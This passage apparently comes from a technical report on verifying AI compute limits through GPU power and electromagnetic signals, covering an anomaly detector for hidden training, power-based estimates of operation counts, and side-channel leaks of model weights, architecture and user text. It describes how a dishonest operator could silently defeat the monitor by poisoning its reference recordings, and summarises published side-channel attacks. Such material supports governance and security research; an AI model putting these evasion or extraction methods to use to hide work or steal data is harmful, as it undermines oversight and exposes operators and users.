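The verifier also needs a threshold that separates ordinary scores from suspicious ones. To set it, Kimpson scored 340 new windows from a different day, half decode and half idling. The threshold was 0.629, the score that 95% of them did not exceed. The windows used to build the forest would have been a poor basis for the threshold, because a forest usually gives lower scores to the examples it was built from than to new recordings of the same work.

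If 5% of permitted windows exceeded the threshold, a GPU scored once every five seconds would produce 36 false flags an hour. The monitor therefore starts an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and ends the alarm after five in a row below it. This removes some isolated errors, but fewer than it would if the windows didn't overlap. The monitor scores a new five-second window every second, so a single odd second of current appears in about five successive windows and could be enough to start an alarm.

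For the main test, Kimpson recorded a day of declared work with 192 hidden episodes of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The recordings cut four episodes short, and the monitor detected all of the other 188. The median delay from the first training step to the alarm was 3.0 seconds. The delay can be shorter than a window because the monitor can flag a window when only its last second or two contain training.

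In 47 of the 188 cases, an alarm was already active when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as detected because the monitor rarely flagged the declared work between episodes. They are weaker evidence than the 141 episodes that started a new alarm.

The monitor still detected all 188 episodes when Kimpson varied the share of threshold windows allowed above the threshold from 1 to 10%, or the alarm rule from two flags in three windows to five in five. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows across five ways of disguising training, although none of the disguises was designed to evade this detector.

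The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but this is very little evidence of how often it would do so during inference. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, ran decode for only 28.5 minutes, and did no declared prefill that day. The monitor raised no alarm during decode, but if false alarms occur at random, a true rate of 6.3 an hour would still produce none in that time about once in twenty. At that rate, each GPU would cause about 150 false alarms a day. Measuring whether the rate is low enough for a busy data centre would take days or weeks of declared inference.

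Kimpson also fitted a classifier to recordings from the same card, including examples of training. Like the signature check, the classifier detected all 188 episodes, and it raised three false alarms during the 28 minutes of decode. Three false alarms are too few to show that the signature check has a lower false-alarm rate. The signature check's clearer advantage is that it detected every episode without needing examples of training.

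The scores also leave only a small margin. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training and non-AI work between 0.66 and 0.71. The only declared windows in the overlap were the first ones of each decode run. The hidden run closest to declared work had a lowest score of 0.658. When Kimpson repeatedly resampled the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold ranged from 0.545 to 0.641. Even the highest threshold would have caught that run, but only by 0.017, and an operator who studied the detector might be able to lower a run's score by that much.

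### When the reference is wrong

The reference consists of the windows used to build the forest and the windows used to set the threshold. If it does not match the declared work, the check can fail in two very different ways.

Inspectors might record decode but forget that the GPU will sometimes be idle. Kimpson reproduced this mistake by building the forest and setting the threshold with decode alone. The monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. In another test, a forest built without prefill flagged every prefill window. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless until somebody corrects the reference, but the verifier can tell from the constant alarms that something is wrong.

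A small change to the same mistake has the opposite effect. Kimpson again built the forest from decode alone, but used both decode and idling to set the threshold. Idling scored very high because the forest had been built without it. Since idling made up half of the threshold windows, the threshold had to rise to 0.786 to leave 95% of the windows below it. Hidden training scored lower than that, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on the declared work.

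The verifier cannot distinguish this silent failure from a working monitor on an honest operator's GPU. The silent failure can also hide one that would otherwise set off alarms. The decode-only forest was not trained on prefill either, so prefill should have set off alarms, but the raised threshold suppressed those too.

An operator could also cause a silent failure deliberately. The operator controls the chips, so a dishonest one could run forbidden work while the verifier makes the reference recordings. The forest might then learn that work as normal, or the threshold might end up too high to flag it. Kimpson added training to each part of the reference and found that enough of it stopped the monitor from detecting some or all hidden training, without causing the false alarms that would normally warn the verifier.

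### Making a reference that works

The verifier therefore has to witness the recordings and be sure that the operator can't train while they are being made. Scher and Thiergart propose temporary code access for this purpose, but leave open how much access would be enough to confirm that the chips are running the code the inspectors read. Kimpson did not test this step, because the reference recordings came from Kimpson's own honest runs.

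The recordings also need to cover several days. In a side experiment, Kimpson built small references from about four minutes of a single decode run. They flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of decode from other days, even though the model and the card were the same. The full reference, with recordings from several days, flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows from four different days, and all 5 were the first window of a run. The share of idle windows flagged varied more, from 0.1% one day to 9% the next. Aliasing, which affects idle recordings most, may explain part of the variation.

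To find out whether a monitor that raises no alarms is working, the verifier can run a known training job on the GPU and see whether the monitor flags it. In Kimpson's experiments, the working monitor flagged every window of such a job, while the monitor with the raised threshold flagged only 0.17%, so a single test run would have exposed the fault. The verifier therefore needs examples of training to test the monitor, even though the monitor doesn't need them to learn.

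A partly damaged monitor may still pass this test, because ordinary training is very different from declared inference. It may then miss hidden training that looks more like the declared work, and Kimpson found such cases. Test runs should therefore include work that resembles the declared work as closely as hidden work might, so the verifier must again consider what a dishonest operator would do.

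A commercial data centre would need a much larger reference than Kimpson's, because an operator may serve dozens of models, with prompts of different lengths and a changing number of users. The verifier may not need a separate detector for each workload, since one forest handled decode, prefill and idling together. But each addition to the reference takes time to record and probably widens the range of signals that the forest accepts, which would make undeclared work easier to hide. Nobody has measured how quickly the range widens, or tested whether the method works on a cluster.

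### What an alarm means

An alarm from a signature check means that the GPU did something unlike its recorded work, not necessarily that it was training. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the classifier raised no alarm. Both results were correct, because the programs were undeclared but weren't training.

A higher score doesn't make training more likely either, because hidden training, open training and non-AI work all scored within the same narrow range. An alarm caused by training also wouldn't prove that a model had improved. In some runs, Kimpson's program carried out the training steps but discarded every weight update, so the model never changed. The check flagged every window of those runs too.

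The check therefore suits some rules better than others. If an operator may run anything except large training runs, most alarms will probably concern permitted work. Kimpson suggests that an agreement could instead require operators to declare every workload. Any undeclared work would then break the rules, whatever its purpose. A company that runs its own models could probably comply, but one that rents GPUs to the public often doesn't know in advance what its customers will run.

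Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, the inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Such an anomaly leads to an investigation but does not by itself establish a violation. According to *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a technical report for the agency's safeguards programme, anomalies and discrepancies normally have innocent causes, and the agency has a process for working out which are significant.

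With GPUs, a mismatch might have an innocent cause, such as an operator's mistake or a necessary change to the declared work. Scher and Thiergart would let inspectors review the relevant code after a mismatch to find out whether the operator broke the agreement or the reference needs updating. They do not settle how much code the inspectors could see or how often they could ask to see it. If the check led to code reviews several times a day, it would give away most of the secrecy it was meant to protect. The verifier could first run a training classifier on the flagged windows and investigate the most suspicious ones sooner, but the classifier's mistakes would affect which alarms get attention.

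### Templates in warhead inspection

Arms control experts have worked on a similar problem for decades. *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Yan and Glaser, 2015) explains that the treaties between the United States and Russia mostly count missiles and other delivery vehicles, and infer the number of warheads from them. Future treaties may limit the warheads themselves, so inspectors would need to confirm that an object presented for dismantlement is a real warhead without learning how it is built.

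Princeton University (2020) describes two ways to verify a warhead. In the attribute approach, inspectors check for general properties of a warhead, such as the presence of plutonium. In the template approach, they compare the object's radiation with a recording from a reference warhead. An attribute test resembles a classifier that detects training, and a template resembles a recorded signature of a chip's declared work. The measurements may be sensitive in both fields. Warhead inspectors would use an information barrier, which is equipment that shows them only whether the warhead passed.

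A template can be quite simple. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes the Trusted Radiation Identification System from Sandia National Laboratories, which compares gamma radiation using only 16 numbers, one per energy band. That system is based on an earlier one that staff at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, have used since 1994 to identify plutonium cores inside their containers.

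Kimpson notes that the harder problem is showing that the reference warhead is genuine. If a state supplies a fake as the template, every matching fake will pass. Hidden training can pass in the same way if it was present in the reference recordings. Inspectors must also make sure that nobody swaps the reference warhead between visits. Sandia National Laboratories (2015) raised this issue, known as continuity of knowledge, in a review of a proposed inspection method.

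Custody is easier for a GPU verifier, because it can copy and keep its reference recording. But the recording can go out of date much sooner than a warhead template. *Chopper* found that a software update can change a program's clock speed, and operators of AI services update their models and software often. Each update that changes the signature requires another recording witnessed by inspectors.

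## Estimating how much computation took place

A signature check can confirm that a chip is doing its declared work, but enforcing a rule such as the US threshold of 10²⁶ operations also requires knowing the total number of operations. An honest operator can supply a fairly good total, and power readings can help to check it. If the operator may be hiding work, the same readings are consistent with a wide range of totals.

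### Counting with the operator's help

The simplest estimate needs four numbers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers should count computation under the EU's AI Act, give it as

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak rate of one chip in operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak that the chips achieved. In one of the European Commission's examples, an image generator took 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s. With a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and a U of 50%, the total is

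200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ operations.

Chips and hours are easy to count, and the manufacturer publishes the peak rate. U is harder to establish, and the 50% in this example is an assumption. If the chips had achieved 28% of the peak rate, the total would fall to 6 × 10²². The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes to be accurate to within 30%.

NVML's utilisation reading can't be used as U because it measures only how much of the time a GPU is busy. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) recorded both the reading and U during almost 3,000 training runs on six GPU models. With one text per batch, the NVIDIA cards were busy 40 to 55% of the time but ran at only about 1% of their peak arithmetic rate. With 128 texts per batch, the six GPU models reached between 15 and 44% of their peak.

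Power is a better guide to how much computation took place. For each GPU model, Enskat and Wiesner fitted a straight line relating power to the percentage of peak arithmetic speed the GPU reached. On the A100, each percentage point added about 4.5 W, and the line predicted power with an average error of 11%. When they fitted a separate line for each number format and batch size, the average error across the GPUs was about 1%, but they measured it on the same runs they had used to fit the lines.

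The model was meant to predict power from arithmetic, so that engineers could simulate the energy use of future clusters. A verifier has to estimate arithmetic from power, which makes the error larger. At the largest batch size, the A100 drew 307 W while doing 28% of its peak arithmetic. An 11% error in that power is 34 W, which corresponds to 7.5 percentage points of peak arithmetic, or more than a quarter of the arithmetic performed. With a 1% error in power, the estimate would be off by only about 2%. Knowing the number format and batch size therefore helps a verifier a lot, if the operator is willing to disclose them.

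The straight-line relation between power and arithmetic rate also fails when memory limits the work. With one text per batch, the A100 ran at 0.4% of its peak arithmetic rate but still drew 189 W.

### Two small trials

In 2026, a researcher tried to count training operations from power readings on two small machines. The first was a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer from NVIDIA that draws at most 25 W. A script trained small language models on random tokens, and a standard software tool calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices. The estimate started from the measured energy and subtracted whatever had not gone into arithmetic:

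operations = (E_net − e_m × D − P_x × t) / e_c

E_net is the energy used above the idle level. D is the amount of data moved to and from memory, and e_m is the energy per unit moved. P_x is a constant power allowance for other parts that run during a job, such as the processor and fan, and t is the job's duration. Subtracting e_m D and P_x t from E_net should leave the energy used for arithmetic, and dividing that by e_c, the energy per operation, gives the number of operations. The researcher chose e_m, P_x and e_c to fit runs with known totals, then applied the formula to other runs.

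The researcher tried 26 training configurations and kept the 21 that held the GPU busy at least 80% of the time, since a real developer would want to do the same. The researcher used 14 of these to set the constants and the other seven to test the result, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The average error was 4.5%, and overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. But in 59% of the splits, the estimate for at least one of the seven test configurations was off by more than 10%.

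The second machine was a workstation with two V100s. Each card trained a full copy of the model, and the two exchanged gradients over NVLink after every step. The formula had an extra term for that traffic. With 88 configurations and ten recordings of each, the errors on configurations held back for testing were larger than on the Jetson:

| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Formula with power, memory activity and NVLink traffic | 15.1% |
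| Formula with power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network with all three signals | 10.4% |

The formula was more accurate without the two traffic signals, which surprised the researcher. This helps a verifier, because a power meter is much easier to install than equipment that measures traffic inside a server. When the researcher tried to fool the estimators, the most effective method raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low.

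Both trials were easier than a real inspection. Each used a single number format, 32-bit on the Jetson and 16-bit on the V100s, which removed the largest source of variation in energy per operation. The researcher also calibrated and tested each estimator on the same machine with the same training script. A verifier would have to handle thousands of chips, running programs not used for calibration.

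The percentage error probably wouldn't shrink much over a longer run. If a configuration uses unusually little energy per operation, it does so at every step, so the estimate stays too low by the same percentage. If estimates can be 20% too low, a verifier trying to catch every run above a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to investigate all estimates above 8 × 10²⁵, and some of those runs would be within the limit.

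A verifier's count of operations may also differ from the legal count. The European Commission lets developers leave out calculations that a chip repeats only to save memory, but these still use energy. A run that repeats the whole forward pass does eight operations per weight per token instead of six, so even an exact count of the chip's operations would be a third higher than the legal count.

### Why one trace fits different amounts of work

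Calibration in these trials depended on knowing what kind of work the machines were doing. An outside meter measures only power, which is the energy per operation times the rate of operations, plus overhead.

In an invented example, one GPU does 100 trillion operations per second at 2 pJ each, and another does 200 trillion at 1 pJ each. Both use 200 W for arithmetic. If their overhead is also the same, their power traces are identical, but after an hour the first has done 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations and the second 7.2 × 10¹⁷. A more precise meter wouldn't distinguish them, and neither would a longer recording, which only averages out random measurement noise.

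Legal definitions of computation make the estimate harder. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their number format, but the format alone changed the energy per operation on an A100 by a factor of 13.5. Two runs with the same legal total can therefore use very different amounts of energy.

A verifier can still put an upper limit on how much undeclared work could have taken place without making the power reading suspicious. Kimpson and colleagues, whose A100 measurements supplied that factor, derived such a limit, which they call β.

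### Deriving the limit

Suppose an operator declares a number of operations for some period. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the power meter is perfect and tamper-proof. They also assume that the verifier has confirmed by other means that the declared work took place in the declared number format, which a power meter can't confirm.

The machine's capacity is the number of operations it could do in the period at F, its peak rate in the declared format. β is the largest number of undeclared operations consistent with the power trace, divided by this capacity, and h is the share of the capacity that the declared work uses.

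The first cap on hidden work comes from energy. The verifier knows only that a declared operation uses between r_low and r_high joules, and that the overhead lies somewhere in a range of width ΔP₀. An honest operator's work might use the highest values, so the verifier has to accept any total up to that level. If the actual values are the lowest, part of the accepted power remains unused. The declared work runs at an average rate of hF, so the unused part is

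(r_high − r_low) × hF + ΔP₀

Hidden work could use this power without making the total suspicious. If each hidden operation takes at least r_hidden joules, dividing by r_hidden gives the highest possible rate of hidden operations. Dividing again by F expresses that rate as a fraction of capacity:

energy cap = s × h + b

where s = (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden and b = ΔP₀ / (r_hidden × F).

The energy cap rises with h because the verifier is uncertain how much energy each declared operation uses. The more operations an operator declares, the more energy use can go undetected because of that uncertainty.

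The second cap comes from time. The declared work needs at least a share h of the period, even at peak speed, so at most 1 − h is free. Hidden work may use a faster number format. If its peak rate is γ times that of the declared format, then

time cap = (1 − h) × γ

β is the smaller of the two caps. The energy cap rises with h and the time cap falls, so β is largest where they are equal. Solving sh + b = (1 − h)γ gives

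h* = (γ − b) / (s + γ)

and putting this back into either cap gives

β* = γ(s + b) / (s + γ)

The operator decides how much work to declare, so β* is the value that a verifier has to plan for.

### The numbers for an A100

Kimpson and colleagues worked this out for declared work in 16-bit format and hidden work in 8-bit integers. They used these inputs:

- Declared work takes between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation, the range they measured for 16-bit multiplications.
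- Hidden work takes at least 0.51 pJ per operation. This is slightly below the 0.53 pJ they measured for an additional 8-bit multiplication of zeros, to allow for statistical error.
- The overhead varies by 41.2 W, which is the range of their idle readings widened by 5% at each end in case the meter was inaccurate.
- The published peak is 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit format and 624 trillion in 8-bit, so γ is 2.

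The rest is arithmetic:

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

The two caps are equal when the declared work uses 42% of capacity. The table shows how β changes below and above that point.

| Declared use of capacity | Energy cap | Time cap | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
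| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At 100%, no time is left for hidden work and β is zero.

A value above one means that the meter can't rule out more hidden operations than the machine could do if it spent the whole period on declared-format work. This is possible because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the free 58% of the period has room for 2 × 0.58 = 1.16 times as many operations as the machine could do in 16-bit over the whole period. In this worst case, hidden operations outnumber declared ones by almost three to one.

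Kimpson and colleagues reached 1.16 by choosing the value in each range that most favours the operator, but they don't show that one program could reach all these values at once. An experiment on another A100 showed that at least 0.41 of the ambiguity is real. The published peak rates also favour the operator, and replacing them with the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues' own test programs reached lowers γ to 1.25 and β* to 0.91.

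In another respect, 1.16 may be too low, because the calculation leaves out the factor of about 1.5 that Kimpson and colleagues assume for the effect of clock and voltage on the energy per operation. The clock stayed within about 3% of the same speed during the measurements of declared work, but an operator can usually choose the clock. Multiplying the upper end of the declared range by 1.5 would raise β* to about 1.45. β* can never exceed γ, because the time cap still applies.

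### What more information is worth

A verifier who knows more than the power reading can narrow the ranges. Kimpson and colleagues add one piece of information at a time, and each row of this table includes the information from the rows above it.

| What the verifier adds | What changes | β* | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check of the declared number format | declared work takes 1.10 to 2.19 pJ | 1.16 | measured ranges, and a check by other means |
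| Re-running the declared work | uncertainty in its cost falls to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | assumes a known clock and data locality, and similar hardware |
| A restriction on the type of hidden work | hidden work takes at least 2.53 pJ, not 0.51 | 0.071 | assumes what the operator would want to hide |
| A narrower range for idle power | overhead varies by 31.3 W, not 41.2 W | 0.059 | assumes the card never cools down |

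**Re-running the declared work.** The verifier repeats the work on its own hardware with the original inputs and measures the energy, so it no longer has to allow for every possible set of operand values. Some uncertainty remains because the verifier's chips are not the ones the operator used. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 pJ per operation, based on the small spread between A100s of the same model. With the 0.2 pJ they suggest for chips from different manufacturers, β* would be 0.54 instead of 0.34.

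The benefit largely disappears if the verifier doesn't know the operator's clock speed. Suppose the declared work takes 1.5 pJ per operation at a low clock and voltage. With the assumed factor of 1.5, it would take 2.25 pJ at a high clock. The verifier would measure the energy per operation at its own clock speed, but would have to allow for the whole range of 0.75 pJ, which is more than two thirds of the original 1.09 pJ. In this example β* is about 1.0, close to its starting value. Kimpson and colleagues also get about 1. None of the ways to learn the clock speed independently is ready for use.

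Re-running also requires the operator's code, weights and inputs, so the check is no longer content-agnostic. The operator would probably agree only if the re-run took place in a secured cluster from which the verifier couldn't copy anything.

The figure of 0.51 pJ per operation comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. An operator who breaks an agreement presumably wants a useful result, such as a trained model. Kimpson and colleagues therefore replace that figure with 2.53 pJ, which is the lower of their two figures for a real language-model layer, with a small allowance for error. Each unused joule could then power only a fifth as many hidden operations.

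This step lowers β* by the largest factor, from 0.34 to 0.071, but is hard to justify as a general rule. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that two configurations of one layer do not set a minimum for all useful computation. Their other measurements suggest the true minimum is lower, since large 16-bit multiplications of random numbers took less than 2.2 pJ per operation, even with a share of the overhead included. If useful hidden work took 1.5 pJ per operation, β* would be about 0.12.

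One could instead assume that hidden training uses 16-bit numbers, because training a leading model from scratch in 8-bit integers isn't practical. The minimum energy for hidden work then rises to 0.76 pJ and γ falls to 1, so β* is 0.66 without re-running and 0.23 with it. This assumption may not hold on newer chips, which also offer 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that developers have already used for training.

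**Narrowing the idle power range.** A card that works throughout the period stays warmer than the card that gave the lowest idle reading, so Kimpson and colleagues keep only the idle readings taken while a program was open and its data was in memory. This reduces β* only from 0.071 to 0.059. Uncertainty about the overhead accounts for about 70% of the remaining β*, and a trusted direct measurement of the overhead could halve β* to 0.030.

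All of these values use only the total energy over the period. The shape of the trace adds no information if the energy per operation and the overhead can change freely from moment to moment. Real chips can't change them arbitrarily fast, so a verifier who modelled those limits could probably rule out more hidden work, though nobody has yet calculated how much more.

### From one card to a data centre

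At their peak 16-bit rate, 10,000 A100s could do about 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. If the result for one card applied to all of them, a β of 1.16 would allow 1.1 × 10²⁶ hidden operations, more than the American threshold for a single model. A β of 0.34 would allow 3.3 × 10²⁵, and a β of 0.059 would allow 5.8 × 10²⁴. Meter readings alone therefore couldn't rule out a very large secret training run in such a data centre, although the worst case includes operations that wouldn't contribute to training.

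Kimpson and colleagues do not offer a formula for a whole facility. How much work an operator could hide depends on how it divides the declared work among the cards and how it mixes number formats. The measurements came from the cards' own energy counters, whereas a meter on the building's supply would also include cooling and power conversion losses. Uncertainty about these would widen the overhead range and increase β. Newer GPUs differ in energy use and peak rates, so a verifier would have to repeat the measurements for every GPU model in the building.

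## What the same signals reveal about models and users

A verifier needs more detailed readings to estimate hidden computation more tightly, and operators have reason to resist them. People who propose monitoring GPUs from outside usually want the measurements to be content-agnostic, but whether they are depends on what someone could later infer from the recordings. Most of the evidence on this comes from security researchers who were trying to steal secrets.

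An operator has four kinds of secret to protect:

- The **weights** are the trained model itself. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for its training.
- The **architecture and settings** include the number, type and size of the layers and the batch size used in training. They help a competitor build a similar model, and they help an attacker find inputs that fool the original.
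- **User data** means prompts and answers, which may contain medical details or business plans.
- **Business volume** is how many requests a service handles and when. A competitor could use it to estimate revenue.

The signals differ a great deal in which of these they put at risk.

### Network structure from a power cable and through a wall

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) recorded the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Their $3 sensor was within a few millimetres of the cable and took 47,000 samples a second. A verifier's equipment would be very similar, since Gargiulo and Kulp's detector also measures the current in the power cable and works well at a comparable sampling rate.

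The GPU, an NVIDIA Titan V, was running inference, mostly with networks that process images. Such a network runs as a sequence of steps, and the current drops briefly whenever the GPU finishes one step and waits to begin the next. Maia and colleagues trained a classifier on recordings of 500 networks and tested it on 64 others. It identified the type of step correctly for 96.8% of the samples and got the whole sequence right for 40 of the 64 networks. A second stage estimated the settings of individual convolutional layers, the main kind in image networks, with 96 to 97% accuracy.

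Maia and colleagues rebuilt seven well-known image networks from their recordings and trained the copies from scratch. The copies did about as well as the originals. A copy of ResNet-101, for example, classified 91.9% of test images correctly, compared with 91.6% for the original.

Most errors were on short or rare steps. The F1 score was 0.99 for convolutions, which take up most of the running time, but only 0.59 for the sigmoid, a quick function that some networks apply between layers. The attacker needs practice recordings from similar hardware. A classifier trained on one GTX 1080 was 94.5% accurate on another card of the same model, but classifiers trained only on newer cards did poorly on older ones. A verifier could easily get suitable recordings, because it knows which GPUs it is monitoring.

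According to Maia and colleagues, the signal depends on the kind of operation and the amount of data, not on the values of the numbers. It would therefore expose a model's architecture but not its weights or user data. Values do have some effect on power, since multiplying zeros takes much less energy than multiplying random numbers. But the difference in power between two sets of ordinary-looking weights is probably far smaller than the difference between either set and zeros.

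In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a 5 GHz antenna to pick up radio emissions from five high-end consumer GPUs, from up to 6 metres away and through walls. The strength of these emissions follows the GPU's memory traffic, which changes from layer to layer. In an early test, the receiver took 8 million samples a second. Over 141,000 inference runs, their system identified the layers with 97.6% accuracy and estimated their settings with 94.0% accuracy. It also covered transformer layers, which most language models use. The researchers did not try to recover weights.

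If an operator's GPUs radiate through an outside wall, this leak exists whether or not anyone officially monitors the building. In a data centre, where many GPUs radiate at once, a cable probe would still make an attacker's job easier because it records one GPU at a time.

Even slow readings from the GPU itself reveal something about a network's architecture. In the MIT challenge, a classifier used one minute of these readings to distinguish 26 network designs with 93% accuracy. It only had to choose among designs in its training data, which is much easier than reconstructing an unknown one, but a competitor might well have a short list of likely designs.

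### Weights from a probe on the chip

Recovering weights takes much better access. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered them from the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, two small NVIDIA computers for devices such as cameras and drones. Their attacker must already know the network's architecture and be able to open the device, place an electromagnetic probe close to the chip, and record it while it processes known inputs. Recording took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano. After another day or two of preparation, the analysis recovered one weight every five or six minutes.

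At five minutes per weight, one computer would need about 76,000 years to analyze a model with eight billion weights. Attackers can divide the analysis among many computers, but even 10,000 would need more than seven years. An image network with five million weights would take 1,000 computers about 17 days, so the threat to small models is realistic. When the researchers reported the problem, NVIDIA recommended that users prevent physical access to their devices.

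Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, extended the attack to the specialised matrix units that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. They recovered all 288 weights in one layer of a small image network on a Jetson Orin Nano, using an average of 100,000 or 300,000 recordings (the paper gives both figures). The earlier attack needed millions. The probe sat directly over the chip and took 20 billion samples a second, about 2,000 times as many as Gargiulo and Kulp's.

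They also tried the attack from a distance, with an antenna 25 centimetres from an RTX 4090 graphics card and then one metre away through a pane of glass. The card was running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The receiver was tuned close to the GPU's clock frequency and took 4 million samples a second. From two million recordings at one metre, they tried to determine a single weight in each of three matrices, assuming they already knew seven neighbouring weights. Each weight had 5,106 possible values. When they ranked these values by fit to the recordings, the true value came first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

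Individual weights affect a GPU's radio emissions, and the effect is measurable at one metre. But Horvath and colleagues say that the long-distance attack is not yet practical, and that extracting a whole model remains difficult even at close range. They expect metal shielding to stop the leak at a distance. An operator could add shielding without disturbing a verifier's cable probe, as long as the probe is inside the shielding.

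These results are less worrying when the probe is on the power cable. The information about weights was in fast emissions from the chip itself, and capacitors on the card smooth out most fast variation before it reaches the cable. None of these attacks obtained weights from the cable.

An antenna deserves more caution. Kimpson, Baker and Graham suggest that a verifier might place one beside the rack to read a GPU's clock speed, but the long-distance attack in *Kraken* used the same kind of antenna, tuned to the clock. A receiver that reported only the frequency and stored no recording would reveal much less.

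### User text from the choice of experts

Mixture-of-experts models create a risk to user data that dense models largely avoid, because a dense model runs the same sequence of operations whatever the text is about. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains subnetworks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The choice depends on the text, so someone who learns which experts ran learns something about the text.

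Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, measured how much text can be recovered from a model's expert choices. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model that picks 4 of 32 experts for each token in each of its 24 layers. They recorded these choices for 100 million tokens of web text and trained a second model to reconstruct the text from the choices alone. On new passages of 32 tokens, it got 91.2% of the tokens right. A simpler version that considered each token separately got 63.1%, so the neighbouring tokens help a lot.

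Nuriyev and Kulp ran the model themselves and had it record which experts it used, rather than inferring these choices from physical measurements. They consider it plausible that power or electromagnetic measurements could reveal them, but did not test this. They also assumed that the attacker knows the choices in all 24 layers and can practise on a model of the same family. Replacing some of the choices with random ones made the attack less accurate but did not eliminate the leak.

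In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) did obtain the choices from a machine that belonged to someone else in their scenario, but they used software. Their attacker runs a program on the victim's computer and either observes components it shares with the model, such as caches, or reads the GPU's performance counters. The test machine had an AMD processor and an NVIDIA RTX A6000, and the main target was DeepSeek-V2 Lite. When prompts followed a standard health-record form, the attack inferred private details such as the patient's illness with 99.8% accuracy. It also reconstructed 92.8% of the tokens in the model's answers when the model ran on the processor, and 82.5% when it ran on the GPU.

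Prompts in ordinary sentences were harder. Even with perfect knowledge of how many tokens each expert had handled, the attack on DeepSeek-V2 Lite identified the illness in 56.5% of short prompts, compared with less than 1% for a random guess among the 116 illnesses. On a model with only four experts per layer, the attack's success rate was 9.5%. The share of answer tokens recovered also fell, from more than 90% to between 68 and 86%, when the attacker had practised on text about a different subject.

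Other recent attacks on user text also use software. Gao, Hu and colleagues, in *I Know What You Said*, inferred the prompts and answers of locally run language models from patterns of cache use. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) reconstructed answers from cache traces, with success rates of about 56 to 87% on one collection of conversations and 78 to 93% on another. Its reconstructions often kept the subject of a passage even when individual words were wrong.

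A probe on a power cable can't observe a cache, so these attacks wouldn't work with one. But a verifier that installed a monitoring program on the operator's machine would have much of the access these attacks require. A profiler would be especially risky, because the GPU counts in *MoEcho* came from an NVIDIA profiling tool.

Physical measurements might reveal which experts process each token in a mixture-of-experts model running on a large cluster, where operators often place different experts on different GPUs. Nuriyev and Kulp point out that an attacker may then only need to detect which GPU is active. A verifier with a probe on every GPU would record this information. In a busy service, each GPU handles tokens from many users at once, which should hide most individual routing choices, but an experiment would have to show how well.

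User data can also affect the physical signals in dense models. *Kraken* reports a statistical difference, across 50,000 recordings of an RTX 4090, between runs with a fixed input and runs with random inputs. Reading a prompt that a user sends only once would be much harder than detecting this difference over thousands of runs.

### Traffic and the size of a training run

Business volume is the hardest of the four secrets to protect. In the radio recordings of the RTX 4090, Horvath and colleagues could count the tokens the model generated, because each appeared as a separate pulse. Larger batches took longer, so the timing also gave some indication of how many requests the card was processing together. A verifier can learn much of this without an antenna, because power and utilisation readings show when a service is busy and a meter on the building shows how demand changes over the day.

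The rhythm of a large training run can also be used to estimate the model's size. Suppose a meter shows a one-second cycle in a building with 4,000 GPUs, each sustaining about 400 trillion operations per second. Each training step then takes at most 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. At six operations per weight per token, the number of weights times the number of tokens per batch is at most about 2.7 × 10¹⁷. If the batch holds four million tokens, the model has at most about 67 billion weights.

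A competitor would have to guess the batch size and the speed of the GPUs, so its estimate of the model's size might easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Even a rough estimate could be valuable if the model is unannounced. The operator can't hide the model's size without hiding the rhythm, which the verifier needs in order to detect training.

The table compares what these studies recovered from each type of signal. A dash means that none of them recovered that secret from that signal.

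| Secret | GPU readings or building meter | Field or current at the power cable | Probe or antenna near the GPU | Software on the same machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | – | – | one small layer at the chip; single weights at 1 m | – |
| Architecture and settings | which of 26 known designs | layers and their settings | layers and their settings, up to 6 m away | – |
| User data | – | – | – | private details and answers |
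| Business volume | busy and quiet periods | busy and quiet periods | number of tokens generated | number of tokens generated |

The entries for busy and quiet periods follow from how power and current vary with load. The others are experimental results.

### How much a month of readings can hold

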